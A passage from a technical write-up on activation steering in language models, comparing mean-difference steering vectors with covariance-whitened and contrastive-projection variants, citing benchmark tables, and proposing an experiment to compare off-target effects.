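| Whitened cosine | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
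| Probe at the same steering vector | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe after estimating the change at a later layer | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |

Estimating how the later layers transform the vector gave the best of these predictions on all three models. This fits the argument about J, since activation covariance contains no information about those layers.

The closest test of covariance-based steering comes from Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They start with the difference between the target concept's mean activation and the average of all the concepts' means. They then compute

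A = S_target − rS_other

where S_target measures how activations for the target concept spread around that overall average, S_other is the average spread for the other concepts, and r controls how strongly the method penalises the latter. They keep only the part of the mean difference that lies along the leading eigenvectors of A. This discards directions in which the other concepts vary a lot but the target does not. Unlike whitening, it doesn't rescale the directions it keeps.

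The method beat the six other activation-steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The scale is 0 to 2 in the first row and 0 to 100 in the others.

| Task | Plain mean difference | Projected, fixed settings | Projected, tuned settings | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assorted concepts | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Truthfulness | 84.8 | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 |
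| Personality | 77.2 | 76.5 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Emotion | 78.9 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 76.7 |

Some of the advantage depends on tuning, and with fixed settings the method did slightly worse than the plain mean difference on personality.

In a separate experiment, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of the examples from one group of topics, so that the mean differences also reflected topic. Without the projection, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. With the projection, the cosine was 0.071 and the score was 0.543. The projection could remove this confound because it used the other concepts' examples to identify directions that were not specific to the target. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ would not reliably do so. The scores measure the target concept, relevance and fluency, but not changes in other concepts.

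### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the off-target effects of steering a hidden layer with δ and with Σ⁻¹δ when both have the same effect on the target. The distinction between filters and patterns suggests that δ, the pattern, should have smaller off-target effects.

Noise could reverse this prediction. Suppose the covariance is diag(10,000, 1), the true mean difference is (0, 1), and each group has 50 unpaired texts. The error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of 20 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. A typical estimate might be (20, 1), which is almost perpendicular to the true difference. Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ gives (0.002, 1), which is close to the true difference. But if the concept lies in the high-variance direction, the multiplication magnifies the error instead, as in the earlier example with the same covariance matrix. Whether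 whitening helps therefore depends on the variance along the concept's direction and the amount of data.

Estimating Σ is hard with the amount of data researchers often use. Yang and colleagues had 72 pairs of responses per concept. With one activation per response, the within-group covariance would have no variance in at least 2,162 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, so a researcher would need to add regularisation or estimate Σ from a larger collection of ordinary text.

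A fair experiment would compute δ, Σ^(−1/2)δ and Σ⁻¹δ from the same examples, with several levels of regularisation and more than one source of text for Σ. It would scale each vector until all three had the same effect on the target concept in new prompts, then score a broad set of other behaviours, such as the 67 that Ong and colleagues used. Repeating the comparison with more examples would help explain any advantage of whitening. If the advantage disappeared as the estimate of δ improved, whitening had mainly reduced noise. If it remained, whitening would be changing the direction in a useful way that the distinction between filters and patterns does not predict.
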